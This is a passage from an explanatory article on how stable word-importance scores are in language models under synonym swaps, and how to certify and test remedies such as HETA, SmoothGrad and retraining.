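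Jin and colleagues also certify the prediction, and they reveal words instead of replacing them. But the formula holds for any event that either happens or doesn't, so a tester can apply it to synonyms. The tester draws 738 random versions of a text from a fixed list of fair synonyms and counts how often the top word stays the same. If it stays the same in 90% of them, the true share for that list is between 85% and 95%, with 95% confidence. This takes 738 gradients per text with gradient norms, which is feasible, but 3.7 million model runs with LIME at 5,000 samples. The guarantee covers ordinary swaps from that list, but the worst one could still change the top word.

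Yin and colleagues tested a scoring method called Certify, which computes provable bounds on the model's output near the text and uses the coefficients of the lower bound to score the words. Despite its name, it doesn't certify that the scores are stable. On the BiLSTM, its stability was practically the same as that of gradient times input, and the bounds couldn't be computed for BERT.

### Remedies for large generative models

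*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) gives a rough idea of how unstable the scores can be on larger models. It added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of most important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets were the same size, an index of 0.45 means they shared about 62% of their tokens. These models are now well behind the best, and the differences between them may be due to chance, since each was tested on only ten prompts.

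*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* is one of the few recent methods that aims at stability on generative models. Its score for a token has three parts:

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that attention passes to the predicted token. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes when the token's embedding changes, and is included to detect tokens that matter even though their gradient is close to zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable.

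In the toy model with noise of 0.1, the curvature is 2.8 for both words before and after the swap, so this part is stable. But the curvature is always the same for both words, even when "tedious" has a clear lead. It shows that the words interact but not which one determined the output, so the other two parts are needed to tell them apart.

HETA's main test used 2,000 paragraphs, each combining an irrelevant story with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The measure is the share of the scores on relevant words in the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA reached 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and the best competing method reached 3.35 to 3.78. HETA's scores are never negative and are supposed to add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, and these figures must be on some other scale. The test measures whether the scores fall in the right passage, but not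 whether they stay stable under rewording. The evidence on stability is the comparison of active and passive sentences described earlier. HETA also takes a lot of computation, because it needs several curvature calculations and a separate masked run for every token.

When a model is only available through an interface, the practical options are to score phrases or whole passages, draw more samples, and average over paraphrases. All three need only the model's outputs, although many interfaces don't provide the probability of a chosen answer. There appear to be no published results on how well any remedy handles synonym swaps on a large current model.

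### Checking a remedy

A remedy should make the scores more stable without making them less faithful. The first step in testing one is to run a new worst-case search against the new scores, because the swaps that disrupted the old scores may be harmless to the new ones while other swaps do more damage.

The choice of similarity measure also matters, because simply making the words' scores more equal can raise some measures. In the toy model, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Moving every score nine tenths of the way to the average gives (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The top word still changes, and the rank correlation is still −1. DARE's main results are cosine similarities, so they would be more convincing with rank correlations beside them.

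SmoothGrad's scores of (0.56, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.56) look just like blurred ones. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a text in which one word clearly matters more, and a measure of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues defined one such measure, infidelity, as the error when the scores are used to predict the effects of changes to the input. The table gives the infidelity in the toy model for random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1. "Blurred" means the plain gradient mixed with equal scores until it matches SmoothGrad on the near tie.

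| Scores | Near tie ($u=1.00$, $v=0.98$) | Clear lead ($u=1.00$, $v=0.30$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0079 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0 |
| Blurred gradient | 0.0040 | 0.0039 |

SmoothGrad and blurring both halve the error on the near tie. When one word has a clear lead, SmoothGrad adds no error, but blurring makes the scores wrong. A test set of only ambiguous texts would therefore not reveal the error that blurring adds. The comparison also depends on the size of the changes, because the plain gradient is exact for very small ones, even on the near tie.

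On real text, testers can check a remedy in two ways, by deleting the highest-scored words and by replacing them with plausible alternatives. Each test favours the scoring method that resembles it, so the remedy should do no worse than the old method on either. Yin and colleagues removed the highest-scored words in one test and kept only those words in another. PGDInp did better than gradient times input on both tests for all three BERT datasets.

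If a remedy retrains the model, the retrained and ordinary models also each need their own baseline with random words deleted, because deleting the same share of words may lower one model's output more than the other's, regardless of the scores. If the gap between deleting top-scoring words and deleting random words is as large for a FAR-trained model as for the ordinary one, the scores have become more stable without becoming less faithful on that test.
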